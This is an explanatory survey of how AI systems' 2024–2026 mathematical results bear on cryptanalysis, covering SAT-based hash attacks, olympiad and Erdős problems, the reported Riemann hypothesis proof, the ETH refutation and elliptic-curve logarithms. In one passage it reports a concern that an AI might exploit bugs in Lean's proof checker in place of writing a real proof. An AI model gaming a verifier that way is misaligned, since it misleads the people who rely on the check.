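The hash function SHA-256 processes each block of a message in 64 steps. A collision is a pair of different messages with the same hash, and researchers measure progress by how many steps their attacks cover. In *SHA-256 Collision Attack with Programmatic SAT*, Alamgir, Nejati and Bright (2024) reached only 28 steps with a SAT solver alone. They then connected the solver to a computer algebra program that detected contradictions and made deductions the solver would have missed. The combination found a collision for 38 steps, although the attacker had to choose the starting value, which is fixed in the real function.

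This attack used no machine learning. The extra ten steps came from human knowledge of SHA-256, written as code. Florian Mendel, Tomislav Nad and Martin Schläffer had already reached 38 steps in 2013 with a specialised search program, and Yingxin Li, Fukang Liu and Gaoli Wang reached 39 in 2024.

### Speed-ups measured in bits

The table converts some of these gains into bits of security, as if they carried over unchanged to an attack on a cipher.

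| Change | Test problems | Gain | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned pair choice (Peifer and colleagues) | two-term polynomials, 3 variables | 1.6 times fewer additions | 0.7 |
| Learned pair choice (Shafiq and colleagues) | 3 variables, degree up to 15 | 1.6 times faster | 0.7 |
| Transformer for border bases (Kera and colleagues) | 5 variables | 2.9 times faster | 1.6 |
| The same, after faster elimination | 5 variables | 1.5 times faster | 0.6 |
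| Faster elimination, no learning | 5 variables | 8.6 times faster | 3.1 |
| Learned SAT weights (Tönshoff and Grohe) | best cases | over 2 times faster | over 1 |

A thousandfold speed-up would reduce an attack of 2^128 operations to about 2^118, which would still take a machine performing 10^18 operations a second about ten billion years.

A better heuristic could do more than this if its advantage grew with the size of the problem. Suppose a solver would otherwise have to guess all 128 bits of a key, but better choices let it deduce one bit after every three guesses. It would need to guess only 96 bits, which would reduce the number of cases from 2^128 to 2^96, and the saving would be larger for longer keys.

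There are small signs that the advantage of learned heuristics grows with the size of the system. The border-basis transformer gave no speed-up with three variables, a factor of 1.6 with four and 2.9 with five. But with the faster elimination routine, it made no difference until there were five variables. In experiments by Shafiq and colleagues, the networks beat the degree rule by a factor of 1.3 at degree 5 and 2.1 at both degree 10 and degree 15. A network trained at degree 10 reached a factor of 3.3 at degree 15, better than the network trained at that degree, so better training might raise these figures. All of these systems are much smaller than a cipher's, and we can't tell from a few sizes whether the growth would continue.

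The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 lowered the growth rate for 3-SAT through a new algorithm rather than a learned heuristic for an existing one.

### Hash functions with low degree

Ten bits could matter more for some newer designs. Poseidon is a hash function for zero-knowledge proofs, where every multiplication adds to the work of producing the proof, so its designers used very simple algebra. Many versions raise numbers to the fifth power modulo a large prime, mix the results and repeat, so each round multiplies the degree of the equations by five.

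If an attack reduces to finding a root of one polynomial, the work required is roughly proportional to the polynomial's degree. Each round of Poseidon multiplies the degree by five, which adds log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, of work, so a thousandfold speed-up cancels about four rounds. A common version has 65 rounds, about six more than its designers calculated it needed, as a safety margin. The same speed-up would not cancel even one round of AES, where the sixth round adds about 24 bits of work to the best known attack. This comparison is rough, since real attacks on Poseidon do not all reduce to one polynomial, but it explains why faster solvers worry designers of low-degree schemes more than designers of conventional ciphers. AI has already made some gains against Poseidon.

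People have also found choices that speed up the computation by far more than a constant factor. A list of polynomials is already a Gröbner basis when no two of their leading terms share a variable. In 2024 Augustin Bariant and colleagues used this against Griffin, another low-degree hash function, by ranking the terms so that the natural equations formed a Gröbner basis from the start. That removed the need for Buchberger's algorithm or its successors, leaving only the later steps of the attack. With another trick that skipped three rounds, they solved a standard test problem for seven of Griffin's ten rounds in under four hours on one processor core. They worked out their ranking from the structure of the hash function, whereas Bunch and colleagues' network learns to choose one by trial and error on sample systems.

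## AI proofs, from olympiad problems to research number theory

A better heuristic speeds up an existing method, but inventing a new one usually starts with an argument. Until 2024, AI systems were poor at constructing long arguments. By the end of 2026, they had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in number theory. Factoring and elliptic curves also belong to number theory, which raises the question of whether the same systems will break encryption.

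### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Someone first has to state the problem in Lean, which people did by hand for the first problem of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). That problem asks for all real numbers α such that ⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋ is a multiple of n for every positive whole number n, where ⌊x⌋ means x rounded down. The answer is the even integers. For example, α = 2 works because the sum is n(n + 1), but α = 1 fails because the sum is 3 when n = 2. A language model suggested possible answers, and AlphaProof discarded wrong ones by disproving them.

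A Lean proof is a series of instructions called tactics, each of which replaces a goal with simpler ones. Suppose the goal is to prove that n² + n is always even. An induction tactic leaves the goals of proving that 0 is even and that (n + 1)² + (n + 1) is even whenever n² + n is. The two expressions in the second goal differ by 2n + 2, so an arithmetic tactic can finish the proof. AlphaProof's neural network takes the remaining goals as input, proposes tactics and estimates how many more steps the proof needs. Lean rejects any tactic that does not apply, and a tree search spends most of its time on promising branches.

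DeepMind first trained AlphaProof's network on code, mathematical text and human-written Lean proofs. It then used a language model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements, many of them mistranslated. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each statement and trained on its successes. Mistranslated statements were still useful, because AlphaProof could learn from disproving false ones. For the hardest olympiad problems, AlphaProof also trained for two or three days on variants of each problem, such as special cases.

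AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the last, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2, a companion system, solved the geometry problem. Neither system solved either of the two combinatorics problems. Each solution earned seven points, so the total was 28 out of 42, one point below the gold-medal threshold.

AlphaProof received no reward for an unfinished proof in Lean, so it worked up through easier problems. Training on weakened ciphers would follow the same plan, but the plan suits proofs better because a valid tactic is valid in a problem of any size, whereas the best factoring method depends on the size of the number.

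### Olympiad gold and Erdős problems

In 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 out of 42 at the olympiad, enough for gold. They wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the contestants' time limit and did not use Lean. IMO coordinators graded Google's answers, and three former medallists graded OpenAI's. Both models failed the sixth problem, which asked for the fewest rectangular tiles needed to cover all but exactly one square in each row and column of a 2,025 × 2,025 grid.

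The search-and-check view predicts that systems will do markedly worse without an automatic score. These models worked without one and still did better than AlphaProof, which had used one a year earlier. This counts against the prediction, but not strongly, because the companies said little about how they had rewarded the models in training.

Research problems were harder. Paul Erdős left more than a thousand questions, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects on a website. Some apparently new results on these questions turned out to be old. The Lean FRO, which develops Lean, lists problem 707 as resolved in October 2025 with an AI-written Lean proof. The problem is whether every set of whole numbers whose differences are all distinct is part of a perfect difference set. For example, {1, 2, 4} is perfect modulo 7, because its differences leave each remainder from 1 to 6 exactly once.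 Boris Alexeev and Dustin Mixon proved that {1, 2, 4, 8, 13} is not part of any perfect difference set, and ChatGPT wrote the Lean version. They then learned that Marshall Hall had published a counterexample in 1947, before Erdős asked the question.

In early 2026, Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, a system based on its Gemini model, on 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open. Aletheia produced 212 answers, and experts graded 200. They found 137 fundamentally wrong. Another 50 were technically correct but did not answer the question Erdős meant to ask. Of the remaining 13, eight were already in the literature and five appeared to be new.

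A few weeks later, a group of mathematicians set a fairer test called First Proof, with ten questions from their own research whose answers they had not yet published.

| Test | System | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| IMO 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | 4 of 6 |
| IMO 2025 | OpenAI and Google DeepMind models, each | 5 of 6 |
| Erdős problems listed as open, early 2026 | Aletheia | 13 of 700, five of them new |
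| First Proof, February 2026 | Aletheia | 6 of 10 |

The First Proof questions already had solutions, so they were known to be within reach of current methods. Nobody knew whether the Erdős problems were, which makes them a closer model for attacks on encryption. The rates in the table are out of date because models improved greatly during the rest of the year.

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a much better-known Erdős conjecture, about how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart among n points in the plane. A square grid gives about 2n pairs if the unit is the distance between neighbours. A longer unit can give more. Since 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7², every point far from the edge has 16 others at distance √65, which makes about 8n pairs. Other distances do even better, but Erdős conjectured in 1946 that the number of pairs could never exceed n^(1+o(1)). The model proved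 that for some fixed δ > 0 there are arbitrarily large sets with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs. Nine outside mathematicians checked the proof.

A program search that scored finite sets of points might well have missed this, because if δ is small, the new sets may beat the grids only when n is enormous. Judging factoring methods by their speed on small numbers can mislead in the same way.

### The Jacobian counterexample

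The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, is about maps given by polynomials. The Jacobian is a determinant of partial derivatives. If it is never zero, the map is invertible in a small neighbourhood of every point. The conjecture said that such a polynomial map must then be invertible everywhere, so it could never send two points to the same place. In July 2026 the AI model Fable found a counterexample in three dimensions. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, gives the map, which sends (x, y, z) to the three values

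- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Its Jacobian is −2 everywhere, but it sends the three points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). The first is easy to check because every term with an x or a y is zero. The other two take about a minute to check by hand.

Finding the map is harder. Its highest degree is seven, so the Jacobian could have 1,329 terms besides the constant, all of which must cancel. Three general polynomials of that degree in three variables have only 120 coefficients each, or 360 in total, to adjust. Tao therefore thought it highly unlikely that brute force would find such an example. Mathematicians have since explained the map geometrically, with fewer apparent coincidences. The conjecture remains open in two dimensions.

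This counterexample is the best example of AI succeeding where search is hard. Checking the answer takes almost no computation, but a map with 1,000 of the 1,329 terms cancelled is not obviously close to one with all of them cancelled. Factoring also combines an easy check with little guidance for the search. But a factoring method has to work on many different keys, whereas the counterexample is a single object.

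Like other AI systems, Fable also had decades of human work to draw on. theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes the number theorist Álvaro Lozano-Robledo complaining about a different set of examples that Claude found. Someone had to reverse-engineer them to establish that they used work by Noam Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun.

### From local smoothing to the Riemann hypothesis

On 18 October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and they had a Lean version of the proof the next day. The result implies, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture about how little room is needed to turn a needle. Human mathematicians had proved the three-dimensional case only the year before. AlphaEvolve, which searches over programs, had earlier made a much more limited advance, improving only the smaller terms in a related problem over finite fields.

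The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which is first defined as the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + …. Leonhard Euler showed that this sum equals a product with one factor, 1/(1 − p^(−s)), for each prime p. Bernhard Riemann extended the function to complex values of s in 1859. Each nontrivial zero of the extended function adds a wave to the count of primes up to x that grows roughly like x raised to the real part of the zero. Riemann conjectured that all these zeros have real part 1/2, which keeps the waves as small as possible. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and the usual estimate of that count is 130 too high. The hypothesis implies that the error is less than 550.

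AI reached the proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis in stages. *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* (Howlett, August 2026) reported that Claude had made significant progress on a related problem but could not prove the Riemann hypothesis itself. In October, work on another conjecture showed that a large family of similar functions has no zeros with real part above 1 − 10⁻⁶. In *A quasi-Riemann hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions* (2026), Thorner used the AI system AxiomProver to extend this result to every number field and improve the limit to 1 − 1/6000. This limit still allows an error of about x^(5999/6000) in estimates of the number of primes up to x. When x is a million, that error is about 997,700, far more than the number of primes to be counted. Before these results, however, nobody had proved any limit below 1. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved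 the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), human experts had worked through this proof, unlike other recent proofs by AI.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his account of the work. By that account, Alpöge had the idea of combining two methods that worked in a simpler setting, and steered the work towards the corresponding setting for whole numbers. He writes that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." One of Claude's suggestions was to chain together about √X theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another, when studying primes up to X.

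*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into three steps. The chains of theta lifts give an upper bound, close to √x, on certain sums over primes. The bound holds throughout windows that start as far out as one likes. A zero with real part above 1/2 would produce a wave too large for the bound, so no such zero exists. Because the zeros are symmetric about the line with real part 1/2, none has real part below 1/2 either.

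Marcus (2026) argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* that AI could not have produced the proof alone, because an exceptional mathematician guided it for months. That seems right about this proof, but needing a mathematician would do little to limit capable codebreakers, who also employ them. The speed is more worrying. Alpöge's timeline begins with an OpenAI announcement on 6 October and ends with the generalised hypothesis on 16 November, under six weeks later. People took about five years to develop the number field sieve.

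### Checking 17 million lines

Alpöge's proof is a Lean program of 17 million lines, probably more than all the Lean code people have ever written, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). Alpöge also tried to produce a prose version. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that this version ran to more than 250,000 pages and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

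A Lean proof can mislead if the theorem it proves is not the one people had in mind. In this case, Loeffler and Stoll had added the statement of the Riemann Hypothesis to Mathlib, Lean's main library, before the proof existed (*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, 2025). *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified within a day that the program proved exactly this statement. Several independent checkers accepted the proof.

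One of those checkers was very new and comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, explains that he built it after AI models had begun to find bugs in Lean's own checker and some people had wondered whether an AI might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof. Breitner had not seen an AI do this without being asked to.

Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, cut the program to about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026) records in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that six checkers accepted the short version. Rubinstein is also using AI to help write a guide for human readers. The 265-page draft reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler statements but does not yet prove them.

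De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, object that a proof should give people insight and that these proofs do not. Whatever its merits in mathematics, this objection matters little for codebreaking, because an attacker can use a program that factors large numbers without understanding why it works.

AI also made rapid progress in formalising old proofs. In September 2026 Anthropic published a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of agents wrote in 11 days under one researcher. In October the company Axiom Math announced a Lean version of the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Dozens of agents wrote the Lean version in 24 days and found errors, mostly minor, in the published arguments. These projects were more translation than discovery, although the agents had to fill many gaps. They matter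 for cryptanalysis because people can take weeks to check an attack, as they did with Claude's attack on seven-round AES. If an attack's analysis can be stated as a theorem, agents might check it in days.

### What the Riemann hypothesis implies for cryptography

In *The Riemann hypothesis and cryptography* (Key Material, 2026), the cryptographer Sophie Schmieg writes that the proof means "nothing at all" for cryptography. The hypothesis describes how many primes there are in a given range, but a codebreaker wants to know which two primes divide one particular number. There are about 2^1014 primes below 2^1024, and the hypothesis gives their number to within about 2^517. Knowing the count this precisely doesn't narrow the search for the factors of an RSA key.

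Key generation does use the distribution of primes. To find a 1,024-bit prime, a program tests random numbers of that size, about one in 710 of which is prime. But that frequency follows from the prime number theorem, which dates from 1896. A reader's comment under *New Findings About Prime Number Distribution Almost Certainly Irrelevant to Cryptography* (2018) says that people who implement RSA want to find large primes, whereas people who try to break it "are trying to solve an equation".

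A proof also can't make an existing program faster. If a factoring method relies on the hypothesis being true, an attacker can run it without waiting for a proof. Daniel Shanks's class group algorithm, for example, factors N in about N^(1/5) steps if the generalised Riemann hypothesis holds. For a 2,048-bit number that is about 2^410 steps, far more than the number field sieve needs.

Elliptic curves provide a precedent, because they have their own Riemann hypothesis. Helmut Hasse proved in the 1930s that a curve modulo p has between p + 1 − 2√p and p + 1 + 2√p points. The toy curve modulo 17 must therefore have between 10 and 26 points, and it has 19. The theorem helps designers by guaranteeing that a 256-bit curve has close to 2^256 points, and it led to no attack. André Weil's extension of the theorem gives the bound of 32 on the Walsh values of the AES S-box.

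### Primality testing

The generalised hypothesis does have a consequence for testing whether numbers are prime. It extends the Riemann hypothesis's claim about zeros to Dirichlet L-functions, which track primes by their remainders on division by a fixed number. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) confirms that Alpöge's program proves this version too.

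The usual primality tests build on Fermat's little theorem, which says that if n is prime, a^(n−1) leaves a remainder of 1 on division by n for every whole number a that is not a multiple of n. For the toy RSA number 3,233, 2^3232 leaves a remainder of 1,581, so the number is not prime. This does not reveal its factors, 53 and 61. A computer can therefore show that an RSA number is composite in a fraction of a second and yet be unable to factor it.

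Some composite numbers pass Fermat's test for almost every a. In 1976 Gary Miller found a stricter test and proved that, if the generalised hypothesis is true, every composite number fails it for some small a. Eric Bach later showed that trying every a up to 2(ln n)² is enough, which is about a million values for a 1,024-bit number. The proof of the generalised hypothesis makes this method unconditional.

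This changes nothing in practice, because programs try a few dozen random values instead. Each value fails to detect a composite number with probability at most 1/4, so 40 values all fail with probability at most 2^(−80). Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena also found an unconditional polynomial-time test in 2002, but programs rarely use it because it is slower.

### From proving theorems to breaking codes

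The ability to find such a proof might threaten encryption, even though the proof itself does not. In *Is public-key encryption in danger of collapse?*, Bryan (2026) argues that language models are well suited to attacking public-key schemes and that some schemes may already be broken. Bryan writes as a philosopher and says he is not a number theorist. The 2026 results make his argument harder to dismiss, because the Riemann proof uses theta lifts, Galois representations and other advanced tools from number theory, the field that includes factoring and elliptic curves.

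One objection is that companies choose which problems to try and which results to announce. A list of solved problems gives no success rate unless it also includes the failures. Mowshowitz quotes a reply from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, that earlier results might have been the famous problems that happened to be easy for AI, but people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign. This is a good reply, but it rests on one problem. P versus NP was at least as obvious a choice of warning sign, and it remains open.

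Another objection is that an algorithm is not a proof, but the difference is smaller than it sounds because a bound on an algorithm's running time is a theorem. The proof that the matrix multiplication exponent ω is at most 9/4 produced a faster way to multiply matrices, and the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis was also an algorithm. But a system trained to write proofs that Lean accepts may miss practical factoring methods, since the sieves used in practice have never had complete proofs of their running times.

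A more basic difference is that mathematicians expected the Riemann hypothesis to have a proof, whereas nobody knows whether a fast factoring algorithm for ordinary computers exists for people or AI to find.

The Riemann proof weakens the usual reason for trusting RSA, which is that people have long tried and failed to break it. Mathematicians failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years, then one of them proved it with Claude in a few months. Years of failed human attempts are therefore weaker evidence than they used to be that a problem is out of reach.

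AI's own failures are not much more reassuring, since Claude's failure in August was a poor guide to what would happen in November. Forecasts were no better. Mowshowitz reports that a week before the announcement, forecasters on the site Metaculus still expected a proof around 2035, and that Claude estimated a 0.05% chance of one within a 40-day window.

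## AI results in complexity theory and their cryptographic consequences

Unlike the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, other AI results from October 2026 made some computations faster, at least in theory. They refuted several assumptions that theorists had used for decades to argue that particular problems are hard. Within days, researchers used one of them to obtain a subexponential algorithm for logarithms on ordinary elliptic curves.

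### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The 3-SAT problem is to find true-or-false values for n variables that satisfy every clause in a list, where each clause contains three variables or their negations. Trying every combination takes 2^n steps. *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, an open-problem page last checked in August 2026, gives the record as about 1.307^n steps, or 2^(0.386n). Decades of work had cut the exponent by more than half, but it was still proportional to n.

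Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi conjectured in 1999 that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps. This is the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). Under a stronger version, SETH, the best possible running time for SAT gets arbitrarily close to 2^n as the clauses get longer. Both hypotheses are stronger than P ≠ NP, which would still allow an algorithm to solve 3-SAT in, say, 2^(√n) steps.

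On 26 October OpenAI announced an algorithm that refutes both. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the theorist Lance Fortnow, gives its running time, apart from a polynomial factor, as

2^(O(n log log n / √(log n)))

This holds for clauses of any fixed length, and the algorithm also counts the solutions. P versus NP remains open.

The new exponent is smaller than n by a factor that grows extremely slowly. With base-2 logarithms, √(log n) / log log n is 1 when n is 65,536 and only 2 when n is 2^256. If the constant hidden in the O were 1, the new exponent would not drop below the old 0.386n until n reached about 2^560, a number with 169 digits.

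### Counting solutions with tables

Anthropic posted its own refutation the next day. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* explains that the algorithm turns the task of counting solutions into a problem called a clique sum. A clique sum is defined on K nodes, with a link between every two. Each link carries a string of bits, and each node has a table with a number for every combination of bits on its links. Each setting of all the links therefore selects one number from each table. The clique sum is the product of these K numbers, added up over all settings.

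Take the formula (x or y) and (not y or z) and (not z or not x), which has shorter clauses than 3-SAT to keep the example small. Each clause becomes a node, and each variable becomes the link between the two clauses that contain it. A table has a 1 where the values satisfy its clause and a 0 elsewhere, so a product is 1 only when all three clauses hold. With false before true, the tables are these matrices:

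- x or y: rows (0, 1) and (1, 1)
- not y or z: rows (1, 1) and (0, 1)
- not z or not x: rows (1, 1) and (1, 0)

Multiplying the three matrices and adding the diagonal entries of the result gives 2. The formula does have two solutions, one with only x true and the other with y and z true and x false.

With three nodes, the clique sum is a matrix multiplication. If each link carries λ bits, trying every setting takes 2^(3λ) steps, while multiplying the matrices with the new exponent of 9/4 takes about 2^(2.25λ).

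More nodes allow a larger saving. Suppose each variable appears in only a few clauses, and the clauses are spread evenly over K nodes. Each table then involves a number of bits proportional to n/K, so it has 2^(O(n/K)) entries. If computing the whole sum took little more work than reading the tables, the running time would also be 2^(O(n/K)), and letting K grow slowly with n would make it subexponential. Computing the sum with so little work is difficult. The savings proved so far are roughly what one would get if K grew like √(log n).

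### How the models found the algorithm

Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) states that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October, writing 14 million tokens with no human input. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. The discovery is a clearer case of AI working alone than the Riemann proof, which a mathematician steered.

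Both companies' results come with Lean proofs. OpenAI's Lean version has a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company's manuscripts as "raw research data" and says it asked outside experts to organise groups to study them. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams agreed to examine the ETH proof. Within two days of the announcement, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler proofs with weaker bounds.

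In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated how large a formula must be before OpenAI's algorithm does more than try every combination of values. The version with the best bound needs at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses, and the version in the main text needs 2^(10^10) variables. Both versions are therefore exhaustive searches on any formula that fits in a computer's memory.

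A program search that timed candidates would therefore have scored this algorithm no better than brute force at any size it could test. The discovery depended on reasoning about running times, with no useful feedback from small examples, which counts against the search-and-check view. Lean reliably checked the argument, but only after it was finished.

### 3SUM and shortest paths

Two other assumptions fell earlier in October. They concern problems that computers already solve in polynomial time.

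3SUM is the problem of deciding whether a list contains three numbers that add up to zero. The list −9, −4, 1, 3, 8, for example, contains −9, 1 and 8. The usual method sorts the list and then takes each number in turn. Starting with −9, it adds the smallest and largest of the remaining numbers, −4 and 8, to get −5. That is too low, so it replaces −4 with the next number up, 1, and the total becomes 0. For a list of n numbers, each pass takes at most about n steps, so the whole method takes about n² steps.

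The all-pairs shortest paths problem (APSP) is to find the shortest route between every pair of places in a network of n places. A standard method considers each place as a possible stopover for every pair, which takes about n³ steps.

Most theorists believed that nobody could lower the exponents 2 and 3. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) includes a draft, written about two years earlier, that gives the reasons. Many people had tried and failed, and a faster algorithm for either problem would also speed up 15 to 20 others. According to the draft, 3SUM unfortunately had no counterpart of the Cook–Levin theorem, which ties 3-SAT to every problem in NP. The belief rested largely on failed attempts, as confidence in RSA does.

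On 5 October 2026, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published algorithms with running-time exponents of 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for shortest paths. They had simplified and strengthened a proof that an internal Anthropic model produced. Ignoring constants, the 3SUM algorithm takes half as many steps as a quadratic algorithm when n reaches 2^1,250, and the shortest-paths algorithm takes half as many as a cubic one when n reaches 2^2,000.

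Even ignoring constant factors, the new algorithm does not help much against knapsack schemes, in which an attacker has to find which of n numbers add up to a given total. An attacker can already do this in about 2^(0.5n) time by splitting the numbers into two groups, listing the possible sums in each, and matching the lists. The new algorithm speeds up a slower method, which splits the numbers into three groups, lists the 2^(n/3) possible sums in each, and looks for three sums, one from each group, that give the total. It lowers the time for that method from 2^(0.6667n) to 2^(0.6664n).

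### Encoding a key as a logic problem

The refutation of ETH applies more directly to cryptography. An attacker can encode a scheme as clauses, as for a SAT solver, and run the new algorithm on them, but this works only if the encoding is extremely compact.

Suppose a key has b bits and the encoding needs N variables, most of them for intermediate results. The algorithm takes a little less than 2^N steps, while trying every key takes 2^b. If N is b log b, the algorithm is slower than trying every key, because the extra factor of log b in the exponent outweighs the saving of roughly √(log b). *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) reports the same obstacle for problems that involve finding a connected part of a network. A natural way to encode connection uses about n log n variables, which is too many for the new bounds to help. In his post on Computational Complexity,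 Fortnow also notes that the algorithm gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem or for subset sum, the problem behind knapsack schemes.

OpenAI's result does not speed up attacks on AES either. The quadratic equations that Courtois and Pieprzyk wrote for AES-128 have 1,600 unknown bits. With that many variables and a constant of 1, OpenAI's formula gives about 2^1,670 steps, compared with 2^128 for trying every key.

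Bernardo Subercaseaux observed that the result also covers any problem whose solutions a simple model computer, a multitape Turing machine, can check in T steps. Finding a solution then takes

2^(O(T (log log T)³ / √(log T)))

steps. But checking an elliptic-curve exponent in the usual way involves about b doublings of a point, each of which takes more than b steps. T is therefore over b², or 65,536 for a 256-bit key, and the bound is much worse than trying every exponent.

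An attack taking 2^(b/√(log b)) steps would not speed up factoring or logarithms in finite fields either, because the number field sieve already takes far fewer. It could help only against elliptic curves and lattices, where the best practical attacks are still exponential.

### A subexponential algorithm for elliptic curves

At the end of October, Akshima, Kiltz and other researchers in Bochum posted a preprint with an algorithm for computing logarithms on elliptic curves over a prime field. kjfriedo, in *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*, reports that it builds on the refutation of ETH and runs on ordinary computers. For a field of b bits, the expected time is

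2^(O(b / (log b)^(1/4)))

Earlier subexponential algorithms covered only special families of curves. In *On the discrete logarithm problem in elliptic curves*, Diem (2010) proved a subexponential bound for curves over fields with q^n elements, where n grows but more slowly than log q. Such a field contains a smaller field of q elements, so an attacker can treat points as "small" if their x-coordinates lie in the smaller field, then use index calculus. This definition of "small" doesn't work over a prime field, which contains no smaller field.

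An attacker can still define small points by the size of the x-coordinate. On the toy curve modulo 17, with P = (5, 1), suppose a point is small if x is at most 3. The small points are (0, 6), (3, 1) and their negatives. Two multiples of P turn out to be combinations of them:

- 11P = (13, 10) = (0, 6) + (3, 1)
- 3P = (10, 6) = (0, 6) − (3, 1)

Adding the two lines gives 14P = 2·(0, 6), so (0, 6) is 7P.

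Finding such combinations on a large curve is hard, but a fast algorithm for logic problems could help. A rough calculation reproduces the Bochum exponent, though the proof may take a different route. If the small points are those whose x-coordinates have at most b/m bits, there are about 2^(b/m) of them, and the attacker needs about that many combinations of m small points. Finding each combination means solving a system of equations in roughly mb unknown bits, including those of the running totals.

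If the encoding is compact enough, solving one system takes about 2^(O(mb/√(log b))) steps, leaving out the log log factor. The exponent for the whole attack is then proportional to

b/m + mb/√(log b)

A larger m reduces the first term and increases the second. They balance when m is (log b)^(1/4), where both are b/(log b)^(1/4). The calculation assumes that the number of unknown bits needed for each multiplication of b-bit numbers is proportional to b. Ordinary multiplication circuits need more, and an extra factor of log b would cancel the gain.

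A team at Zhejiang University followed with a version that uses no randomness. According to kjfriedo, it depends on a construction that OpenAI has not yet described. Neither preprint gives a concrete estimate of how much computation an attack on P-256, a widely used 256-bit curve, would take, and nobody has publicly recovered a private key this way.

### The cost at 256 bits

For b = 256, the base-2 logarithm is 8 and its fourth root is about 1.68. With a constant of 1, the Bochum formula gives 2^(256/1.68), or about 2^152 steps, compared with 2^128 for Pollard's rho. The true constant is unknown, and because it multiplies the exponent, small changes in it greatly change the number of steps.

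| Constant | Steps for a 256-bit curve | Key length at which it overtakes Pollard's rho |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2^76 | faster at all practical sizes |
| 0.84 | 2^128 | 256 bits |
| 1 | 2^152 | 65,536 bits |
| 2 | 2^304 | 2^256 bits |
| 10 | 2^1,522 | 2^160,000 bits |

The table also leaves out lower-order factors, which could be large at these sizes. Szeider's thresholds suggest the real figures are nearer the bottom of the table or beyond it. An attack that uses OpenAI's algorithm unchanged solves each of its logic problems by exhaustive search, at any problem size a computer can hold.

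kjfriedo suggests that the preprint may explain recent reports about the safety of 256-bit curves. The formula alone gives no support for that, since it includes no constant.

### Structured LWE

The cryptographer Nigel Smart used ChatGPT to write a derivation of a subexponential bound for structured LWE, the kind of problem that underlies the key-agreement standard ML-KEM. Han, Gao and Hu's bound for ordinary LWE does not carry over to structured LWE, whose coefficients are not independent.

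An attack through logic problems would depend on the structure instead. Ordinary LWE with n unknowns and n equations has n² separate coefficients, so writing the problem down takes far more than n bits. A structured version generates its equations from far fewer coefficients, and fast polynomial multiplication evaluates them in about n log n operations. This is much closer to the limit, but still slightly too many unless the encoding avoids the extra log n. The modulus q can add another factor of log n, because theorists usually let q grow with n, and each remainder then takes about log n bits. Keeping q fixed, for example at ML-KEM's 12 bits, avoids this second factor.

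None of this comes close to threatening ML-KEM at its actual size. The smallest version has 512 unknowns between −3 and 3, which take about 1,500 bits to write down. Even if the encoding needed no other variables, OpenAI's formula with a constant of 1 would give about 2^1,600 steps. AI also found a separate quantum algorithm for structured lattices whose running time grows much more slowly.

### Will the improvements continue?

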